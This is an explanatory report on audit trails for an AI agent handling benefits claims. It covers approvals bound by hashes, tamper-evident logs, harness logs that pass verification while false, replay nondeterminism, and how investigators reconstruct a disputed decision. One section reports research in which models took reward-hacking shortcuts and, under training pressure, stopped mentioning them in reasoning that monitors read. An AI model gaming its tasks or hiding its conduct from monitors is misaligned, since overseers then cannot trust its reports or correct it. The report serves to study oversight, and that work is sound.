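The most useful item for the claimant is "1 of 2", which shows that the model never received the second page. An integrator would probably not record this unless the contract required it. The entry contains neither the letter nor the model's summary. Earlier entries in the same trace cover the summary, and the letter stays in the claim file, where the hash identifies the exact version.

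### Tying an approval to the exact action

A hash function turns any text or file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody has published a way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. An agency can use this to tie Lee's approval to one particular hold:

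1. The agent requests a hold. Software that the agent doesn't control writes the request in a fixed form: place a hold, claim 5512, file version 7, 30 days.
2. That software computes the hash of this text and builds Lee's prompt from the same text.
3. Lee approves. An authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, signs a statement containing Lee's identity, the time, the hash and an expiry time.
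4. The payment system computes the hash of the request it has actually received. It places the hold only if the two hashes match and nobody has used the approval before.

If the agent changes the hold from 30 days to 90 after Lee approves it, the hashes differ and the payment system rejects the change. If the payment system doesn't compare the hashes, the 90-day hold goes through, but an auditor who computes the hash later will find that Lee approved something else.

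If the hash covers only the words "place a hold" and the claim number, extending the hold to 90 days won't change it. If one system writes "30" and the other writes "30.0", the hashes will differ even though the action is the same, and staff may learn to ignore the warning. The hash covers the action but not the text Lee saw on the screen, so an agency worried about misleading prompts should store a second hash of that text.

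It also matters which system records the approval. Zhao gives an invented case in which a firm claims that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Under the firm's policy, before the agent sends an email with an attachment, the authorization server must issue a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one email, the logs of the agent, the server and the mail system match, so the email met the policy. For another, the agent's chat window recorded that a user clicked to confirm, but the server never issued a permission. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the firm's claim. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the only record of the confirmation comes from the software under investigation. For that reason, a local confirmation doesn't count as authorization under the IETF draft.

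The case includes a third email, whose server log the firm lost while moving to new storage. Zhao argues that an auditor should report this email as undecidable, not as a violation, and treat the lost log as a separate finding. That fits the Yellow Book's approach to gaps in evidence. Some auditors will be tempted to hold the missing log against the firm, which would be reasonable if logs tend to go missing whenever a claim is in doubt.

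The same method works for a batch approval, because the fixed text can list forty letters and the hash then covers the whole list.

### What it costs to store

Suppose the agency handles 50,000 cases a month, each case produces 40 events, and each event takes 6 kilobytes. (Even six steps can produce about 40 events, since each step may involve a request to the model, an answer, a permission check, a tool call and a result, with a few more for approvals and errors.) That comes to:

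50,000 × 40 = 2,000,000 events a month

2,000,000 × 6 kilobytes = 12 gigabytes a month

12 gigabytes × 30 months = 360 gigabytes

Many laptops can hold the full 360 gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it all costs about $7 a month. Tools that make logs instantly searchable cost much more, but the agency needs them only for logs from recent months.

The 6-kilobyte figure is the weak point in this estimate, because the agent usually sends the whole conversation so far each time it calls the model, and OpenTelemetry's input field is for that full history. If the conversation grows by 4 kilobytes per call, it contains 400 kilobytes after 100 calls, but a log that stores every input in full will have stored 4 + 8 + 12 + ... + 400 kilobytes, or about 20 megabytes. At 50,000 cases a month, that is a terabyte a month instead of 12 gigabytes. Two one-megabyte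 scans of letters per case would add another 100 gigabytes a month. Storing each message or document once, and having the log entries refer to it by its hash, solves both problems.

Engineers often save money by sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. Keeping one in ten is enough to find out why the agent is slow, but it leaves a 90 percent chance that the trace for claim 5512 is gone. If the software samples single events instead of whole traces, almost no trace will be complete. Sampling can also leave the agency with a claimant's letter in storage and no entry showing which action relied on it. This can happen because OpenTelemetry's conventions allow software to upload content to outside storage and put a reference to it on the span, and they recommend uploading the content even for spans that sampling will discard.

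At 12 gigabytes a month, it's simpler to keep all of the agent's traces and sample only the technical measurements that no reviewer will ask for. Keeping every trace that affects someone's payment and sampling the rest would be a reasonable compromise, but the agency would have to decide what "affects" means, and a claimant is also harmed when the agent wrongly passes over their file.

### Personal data in the log

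According to NIST's guidance on AU-3, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, an audit trail can reveal personal information, especially if it records inputs. The enhancement AU-3(3) limits personal information in logs to the elements that a privacy risk assessment has identified.

Agencies can respond by having the software redact names, wages and similar details as it writes the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends this for sensitive tool inputs. Redaction works well for a bank account number that had no bearing on the decision, but badly for wages in a wage dispute, because a log that reads "employer A reported [removed], claimant reported [removed]" can't show whether the agent compared the right figures.

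Keeping personal data in a separate store is usually better. OpenTelemetry recommends this for systems in live use, partly because it allows separate access controls. An engineer looking for a software fault could see that the agent retrieved letter 2, but only an investigator with permission could open the letter. If the agency has to delete the letter, it can do so without changing the log, which contains only the letter's hash. The investigator could no longer read the deleted letter, but could still use the hash to check whether a copy from the claimant's files is the same document.

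Someone can recover a Social Security number from a plain hash by guessing. A nine-digit number has at most a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes and see which one matches. The usual protection is to add a long random value to the data before hashing and keep that value with the personal data. Once the agency deletes both, nobody can recover the number this way.

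### Hash chains

Hashes can also protect the log as a whole. In a hash chain, the software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0).

Suppose an administrator changes the logged hold on claim 5512 from 30 days to 5 after the claimant complains. This changes the entry's hash and, because each hash depends on the one before it, every later hash too. Anyone who knows the original last hash can tell that someone has altered the log. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries has the same effect.

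*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a version of the chain that also mixes in a secret key. The check caught all 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs, 100 by each of five methods. This shows that the software worked, but the mathematics already guaranteed most of the result. The simulated attacker didn't have the key, whereas an agency's own administrator might. None of the five methods was cutting entries off the end of the log, which leaves a valid chain.

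An administrator who controls a chain that uses no secret key can also change one entry and recompute all the later hashes. An ordinary computer might need only a minute to do this for 2,000,000 entries. Someone outside the administrator's control therefore has to hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. The agency might send one to its inspector general every night. A checkpoint is shorter than a line of text and reveals nothing about anyone's claim. The inspector general can then detect any change to the entries up to that checkpoint, or their removal. The administrator can still alter newer entries unnoticed until the next checkpoint, so an agency that expects tampering should send one every hour or every few minutes.

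*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring an agent's audit trail on a blockchain, a public ledger that many parties maintain jointly. A government agency has little need for one, because its inspector general, a records authority and, if there is a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer could hold copies of the trail.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are awkward when the agency has to prove one entry to an outsider. To check the entry for claim 5512 against the end-of-month checkpoint, the claimant's lawyer would have to recompute the chain from that entry to the end, which could require data on nearly 2,000,000 other events.

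A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, is left. The root is the checkpoint that the inspector general holds.

To prove that the entry for claim 5512 is in the tree, the agency gives the lawyer the entry and the hashes needed to compute the root, one from each level below it. The lawyer hashes the entry, joins the result with the first hash supplied, and hashes the pair, then repeats the last two steps with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the root, the entry was in the log when the inspector general received the checkpoint.

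The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and each level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries, too few for 2,000,000, while 21 levels hold 2^21 = 2,097,152. The proof therefore takes 21 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes. If the log doubled to 4,000,000 entries, the proof would need one more hash.

This suits government records because the lawyer can verify one claimant's entry without seeing any other claimant's. But one of the 21 hashes comes from a neighboring entry about someone else, so the agency should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, as with Social Security numbers.

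### False and missing entries

A perfect chain or tree can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every event.

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its actions. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed that a log can pass hash-chain verification even if the harness wrote it falsely. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's harness, then made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. All 28 logs passed verification. They also examined 16 widely available frameworks for building agents, and in every one the harness was the only writer of the log.

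Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a popular coding agent, accepts only one action at a time from its model. When the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, without logging the reply or the rejection. Replies went missing in this way, or for one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet each log looked complete. A benefits agent built the same way might reject a reply that proposed both placing a hold and asking the claimant for the second page, then log only the model's next reply, which proposed just the hold.

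Careful reading does not reliably reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to judge whether someone had tampered with them. One model flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85 percent of the altered logs but also 42 percent of the untouched ones. A panel of 20 people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered logs.

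Zhao gives a short proof that a log alone can't establish that every hold had approval. The proof compares two possible histories of March. In one, the agent placed 1,932 holds, all with approval. In the other, it placed the same 1,932 and one more without approval, which it left out of its log. The logs are identical, so any method that looks only at the log must give the same answer for both. Signing or chaining the log doesn't help, because the missing entry was never recorded. Proving that the agency broke its rule is easier, because one unapproved hold is enough.

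### A second record of the same events

A second record that the agent's software doesn't write helps reveal omissions and false entries in the agent's log. Dai and colleagues ran their agents in a closed test environment that kept its own ledger of everything passing between the harness and the model, and of what the agent did on the computer. They compared this ledger with the harness's log to find events missing from the log and made-up entries that had no match in the ledger. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed all the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean logs. These were programming tasks in a controlled setting. A benefits agency's agent touches more systems, so the agency should expect more entries that don't match.

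The benefits agency could get something similar by sending all the agent's traffic through a network gateway that a different team runs. The gateway would record every request to the model, every answer and every instruction to the payment system. If the model's host keeps its own copy of each call, the agency can also compare those copies with the gateway's records. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the host's copies matched the ledger byte for byte.

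Comparing the log with the case files is cheaper, and an agency can do it with systems it already has. Suppose the payment system shows 1,940 holds from the agent's account in March, and the agent's log shows 1,935. If 1,932 of them match, eight holds have no log entry and three log entries have no hold. The three entries may be requests that failed, which the payment system's error messages could confirm. The eight unlogged holds are more serious. The agent may have crashed before it wrote the entries, someone may have deleted them, or a member of staff may have placed the holds while logged in as the agent. Zhao's invented case includes a similar extra email, whose origin can't be determined because people and the agent share one account. If an agency follows NIST's advice about unique identities, so that only the agent can use its account, it can rule out the possibility that staff placed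 the holds.

The agency can also prevent some gaps in the log. The payment system could refuse any hold that arrives without a receipt from the log, so that no unlogged hold takes effect. The agent would then stop work whenever the log service fails. This is acceptable for payment holds, because a caseworker can place an urgent one by hand, but it would be a bad rule for the system that shuts a gas valve.

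These safeguards depend on keeping the two records separate. A dishonest administrator who controls the agent's log, the gateway and the payment system can make all three agree. A developer who still has a direct password to the payment system can bypass the gateway completely. The gateway also creates another copy of claimants' letters, so it should keep only what the comparison needs, which will often be hashes, times and claim numbers.

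Some facts leave no trace outside the agency's own software. The gateway can show how much text the model received, but not whether Lee read the file or whether the employer reported the right wages. It can also help show what an agent failed to do, which is one of the hardest things to establish. If every request has to pass through the gateway and the gateway's record for March 3 is complete, the lack of a request to the second wage database is good evidence that the agent never checked it.

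## Reconstructing a disputed decision

With an AI agent's log and a second record to check it against, an investigator can start to work out what happened in one person's case. Reconstruction can have four aims, and an agency may offer evidence for an easy one when the claimant has asked about a hard one. For example, the log may show that the agent read a letter and then recommended stopping a payment, but people can easily mistake this order of events for an explanation of the recommendation.

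| Aim | Evidence it needs | Can an agency achieve it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what happened | A complete trace, the documents as the model received them, and a second record of the same events | Yes, if it planned for this before the decision |
| Show who was responsible | Approval records, permissions and a history of changes to the system | Mostly, though records show who did what and leave blame to others |
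| Repeat the output | The same model, software, hardware, settings and inputs | Rarely, if a vendor hosts the model; more easily, if the agency runs it in a reproducible mode |
| Explain why the system produced it | Many runs on altered inputs, with the model's written reasoning as a source of leads | In part: it can often show which inputs mattered, but not how the model used them |

A benefits appeal usually depends on the first two aims. A claim of discrimination may depend on the fourth.

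### An appeal after 14 months

Suppose the 30-day hold on claim 5512 is still in place on March 24, 2027, when the integrator's agent recommends stopping the benefit for good. Lee approves, and the agency sends a notice. The claimant appeals on May 24, 2028. The agency has kept every record it could need, and an appeals officer works through them:

1. The officer looks up claim 5512 in the payment system. The benefit stopped at 2:40 p.m. on March 24, on an instruction from the agent's account, with receipt number 774310.
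2. The same receipt number appears in the agent's log, in trace T-90467. The trace has 46 entries with no gaps in the numbering. It matches the inspector general's checkpoint from that night, so nobody has altered it since.
3. The trace identifies the model version, dated February 11, and the agent's instructions. These tell the agent to recommend stopping a benefit if the claimant doesn't explain wages above $500. The integrator's change history shows that on February 26 it reduced the maximum length of a document to save money.
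4. The agent retrieved a record of $1,900 in wages from a former employer in January, and the claimant's letter. According to the log, the model received one of the letter's two pages. The officer opens the letter in the claim file and checks that its hash matches. On the second page, the claimant explains that the employer paid November's overtime late, which under the program's rules doesn't affect a benefit for January.
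5. The agent's summary states that the claimant "offers no explanation" for the wages. That is true of the first page and false of the letter.
6. The approval record shows that Lee had the training and authority to stop payments. Lee saw the summary above a link to the letter, opened the wage record but not the letter, and approved after 50 seconds. The action Lee approved is the one that the payment system carried out.
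7. The agency mailed the notice on March 25 to an address the claimant had left. The post office returned it on April 8, and nobody sent it again. The officer therefore accepts the late appeal.

The reconstruction might take an afternoon. It establishes what happened, but several people share responsibility. Lee decided without reading the letter. The integrator shortened the limit, someone designed a screen with a confidently worded summary above a link, and the official who accepted the risk may never have heard of the limit. The records aren't enough to determine how much blame each of them deserves.

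The officer can restore the benefit without replaying anything, because the second page answers the question about the wages. The trace is more valuable for other claimants. A search could find those whose explanations the agent did not receive by listing every entry since February 26 in which the model received fewer pages than the document contains.

### The same appeal without the logs

Now suppose the integrator deleted its logs after 30 days, on April 23, 2027, and the model's developer retired the model that November. Lee approved claims inside the integrator's product, so the approval record went with the logs. The agency still has the claim file, the payment system's entry and the notice. If it kept its security logs for 30 months, it can also show that Lee was logged in at 2:40 p.m. But the appeals officer can no longer answer these questions:

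- Did the model receive the second page?
- Which model version and which instructions produced the recommendation?
- What did Lee see before approving, and did Lee open the letter?
- Did Lee approve this action, or did the software record something else as an approval?
- Would the same model make the same recommendation again, with or without the second page?
- How many other claimants lost money for the same reason?

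Lee can testify, but has handled more than 100,000 approvals since then, at 400 a day. The integrator may remember changing the length limit, but nobody is likely to ask, because nothing in the agency's files points to the change.

The claimant probably still wins, since the letter is in the claim file and the officer can read both pages. A claimant who thought the agent was harsher on people with foreign names would be much worse off, because a letter can't show that. The other claimants lose the most, because the agency would correct claim 5512, blame a careless caseworker, and never look for the other affected claims.

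### Why a replay can give a different answer

An investigator might try to settle some of these questions by replaying the agent's run. The investigator should feed in the recorded search results rather than let the agent search again, because the wage database may have changed in 14 months. A live rerun could also send a real instruction to the payment system.

Even a careful replay can fail to reproduce the original output. A language model scores every possible next token, and software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the top-scoring one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this deliberate randomness from differences that arise in the arithmetic. Saving the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, makes only the deliberate randomness repeatable.

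Identical inputs often produce different text even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the top-scoring token. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,230, because rounding removes each 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

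A model's scores come from enormous numbers of sums like these. To save time, a server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different word. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified changes in batch size as the main reason that hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. The company found that a server gives the same results whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests, but the batch size varies with how many other people are using the server. This contradicted a common explanation, which attributed the varying answers to the unpredictable order in which parts of a chip finish their work.

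The company tested this by giving the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. Later differences produced the rest of the 80 versions.

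Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the software that does the adding with "batch-invariant" versions, which add in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with this fix and 26 without it.

Later systems have reduced the slowdown from making outputs reproducible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, a program for running language models, compared with 62 percent for the original fix. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text the fast way, checks it against a reproducible calculation, and redoes any part that differs. *CoRun* (2026) uses scheduling and padding to give the chips batches of constant shape. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes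 the shape of the calculation only for the requests that need protection. In the paper's tests, one version added less than 1 percent to the response time of ordinary batching.

Qi and colleagues also found the problem in tool calls, where two of 188 test queries produced a different call when the batch changed. That is only about 1 percent of a small test, but a different call could mean that the agent stops a benefit instead of asking for more information. On one type of chip, outputs varied even when the model was handling a single request. In one run, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which was enough to change the rest of the answer.

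None of these methods can recover an old decision. The guarantee from Qi and colleagues holds only if the hardware, software versions and batch settings stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can also change the output, especially in models that reason at length before answering. If the integrator ran the agent in ordinary mode in March 2027, a reproducible rerun in 2028 will give the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer Lee saw.

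To replay a disputed decision exactly, an agency must require the model's reproducible mode before the decision and keep the model afterward. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact reproducibility as a tractable engineering problem and examines which parts of it are needed for governance and what they cost. At a benefits agency, exact reproducibility seems worth paying for when an AI agent recommends stopping someone's payments, but probably not when it sorts mail. If the replayed output matches the log, that is good evidence that the logged output is genuine, because the model is unlikely to produce a forged sentence by chance. A mismatch is much weaker evidence of forgery, since server load could explain it.

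### What repeated runs can still show

If the model is still available, the agency can run the disputed step many times in ordinary mode and count the results. Suppose it gives the model only the first page of the letter, as in March 2027, and the model recommends stopping the benefit in 190 of 200 runs (95 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 92 to 98 percent). The recommendation Lee saw was then typical for those inputs. If the model had recommended stopping the benefit in only three of the 200 runs, the claimant would have lost it because of a rare output, and the agency would have to explain why someone's income depended on a single run.

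Next, the agency supplies both pages and changes nothing else. Suppose the model now recommends stopping in 12 of 200 runs, or 6 percent. The missing page raised the rate by 89 percentage points. These rates also help explain the disputed decision. Without the second page, the model recommends stopping in 95 of every 100 runs. At most six of those 95 would have had the same result with the page, so at least 89, or about 94 percent, depended on its absence, though sampling error makes that figure a little uncertain. This test gives strong evidence that the cut caused the recommendation, without requiring anyone to look inside the model.

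The agency can use the same method to test for discrimination, for example by changing only the claimant's name to one more common in another ethnic group. If the model recommends stopping in 190 of 200 runs with one name and 188 of 200 with the other, the difference is one percentage point, with an interval from about −3.5 to +5.5. That makes a large effect on this claim unlikely but can't exclude a small one. A name is more likely to matter in a borderline claim than in one where the model recommends stopping 95 percent of the time, so the agency should test some borderline claims too.

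All of this requires the model version that made the recommendation, because runs on its replacement only show how the replacement behaves. The runs must also be able to vary, because 200 runs in a reproducible mode with the same seed would all give the same output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for studying the spread of outputs rather than relying on deterministic inference. According to LMSYS, SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request, so an agency could both replay the original run with its original seed and measure the spread with 200 new seeds.

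### Whether written reasoning is evidence of reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they generate this text in the same way as the rest of their output, and nothing guarantees that it reflects what produced the recommendation. The reasoning for claim 5512 might read, "The letter gives no reason for the January wages, so the benefit should stop," which looks like the explanation a claimant wants.

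Researchers have mostly studied what a model's written reasoning reveals by looking for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score but defeats the purpose of the task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to watch another, OpenAI's o3-mini, for shortcuts in programming tasks. They found that reading the written reasoning could be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone, so the reasoning does contain real information. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues agree that reading it has worked, but warn that different training methods or larger models could make it less revealing.

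In one of Google's training runs, a model became less likely to mention in its written reasoning the shortcuts it took. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, and the training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61 percent less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

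Those percentages can be used to estimate roughly how likely it is that a model took a shortcut when its reasoning mentions none. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20 percent of tasks and never mentions one that it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2 percent of its shortcuts out of its reasoning, the chance of a hidden shortcut when none is mentioned is about 3 percent. If it leaves out 36.4 percent, the chance is about 8 percent. An investigator can't make this estimate for a vendor's model without knowing how the vendor trained it, and vendors seldom reveal that.

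Hiding the reasoning is harder when the model needs it to solve the problem. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which models had to answer difficult science questions while making their reasoning appear to be about another subject. Two Gemini models couldn't fool a monitor without a significant loss of accuracy. But newer models can do more without writing anything down. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. The company has since reported that GPT-6 Astra reveals less of its misbehavior in its reasoning than earlier models did. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still found no sign in its tests that Astra could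 disguise complex reasoning that a task required.

These experiments deal with cheating, and a benefits agent has little reason to hide that it misread a letter. The text in claim 5512 is more likely to be sincere but incomplete. "The letter gives no reason" accurately describes what the model received, but the model had no indication that another page existed. Asking the model in 2028 why it made the recommendation would be even worse, because it has no memory of that run and would write a new explanation from whatever the investigator showed it.

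An investigator can still use written reasoning as a source of leads. The sentence about the letter gives the appeals officer a reason to open it. If the reasoning quoted the second page, that would prove the page had reached the model, even if the log didn't show it. A damaging statement, such as "the claimant's name suggests a foreign employer", deserves more weight than a reassuring one, because the training pressures that researchers worry about tend to remove damaging statements. The agency can then test whether the name affected the result by changing it and running the step again.

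### How well people and AI tools find the cause

The officer in the worked case found the missing page quickly because a log field pointed to it. Researchers have tested how well people and AI tools can find the error behind a failed task using only its log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 such logs from multi-agent systems. They looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

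Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the logs, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The best AI method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. These models did much better but still missed the right step in most of the longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used harder material, 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, the original mistake came at least 48 steps before the end.

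| Study | Length of log | AI found the right step | AI found the right agent or role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Mixed | 14.2 percent (best method) | 53.5 percent |
| Zheng and colleagues, newer models | 9 steps on average | 43–52 percent | 57–67 percent |
| Zheng and colleagues, newer models | 29 steps on average | 25–39 percent | 57–82 percent |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 156 steps on average | 24.1 percent (best method) | 51.1 percent |

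The ranges for 29-step logs are less precise than they look. Every percentage is a multiple of one twenty-eighth, so the test probably had only 28 logs of that length, and one log separates the best score from the next. The 51.1 percent for roles in the longest logs is only 10.8 points above the 40.3 percent that would come from always guessing the most common role for each type of task.

People also found the long logs hard. When two annotators labeled the same log for Zhang, Feng and colleagues, they chose the same role 66.1 percent of the time and the same step 40.3 percent of the time. In over a third of the pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 steps apart. In one log, an agent planning a trip read a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. Later checks did not fix this error but did correct an arithmetic mistake elsewhere in the budget, so they would look thorough to an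 investigator who started from the end of the log.

Other researchers report much higher agreement among people, but under easier conditions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement on one set of tasks, after excluding every case in which fewer than two of three annotators chose the same step. In *CUADebug* (2026), annotators agreed on the exact step 85.8 percent of the time, but they could see a machine's suggestion, which may have drawn them to the same answer.

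Some of the disagreement comes from asking for one responsible step when a failure may not have one. *DoVer* (2025) questions some of the "correct" labels in the 2025 dataset for this reason. Claim 5512 has at least three candidates: the step that delivered half a letter, the summary that treated it as the whole letter, and Lee's approval. Fixing any of them could have saved the claimant's benefit. Choosing the earliest suits an engineer who wants to repair the software, but an appeals officer also has to ask why Lee didn't open the letter.

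An agency can still use AI tools to suggest which parts of a long trace to read first. An open-weight model that the agency runs itself may be more useful for this, because the agency can examine the model's internal activity. Zheng and colleagues found that simple statistical tests on the internal activity of small models often located the faulty step when the models' own answers didn't. For one model, the success rate on short logs rose from 14 percent to 48 percent. A vendor that hosts its model is unlikely to give an investigator access to its internal activity.

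An investigator should also check what the tool looked at. *DataTrace* (2026) scored AI agents on whether they found the cause of a database fault and whether they had inspected the evidence for it. Stronger models solved more cases, but agents still reached some correct answers without inspecting the evidence. An auditor who received such an answer about claim 5512 would have to read the letter before using the answer in a finding.
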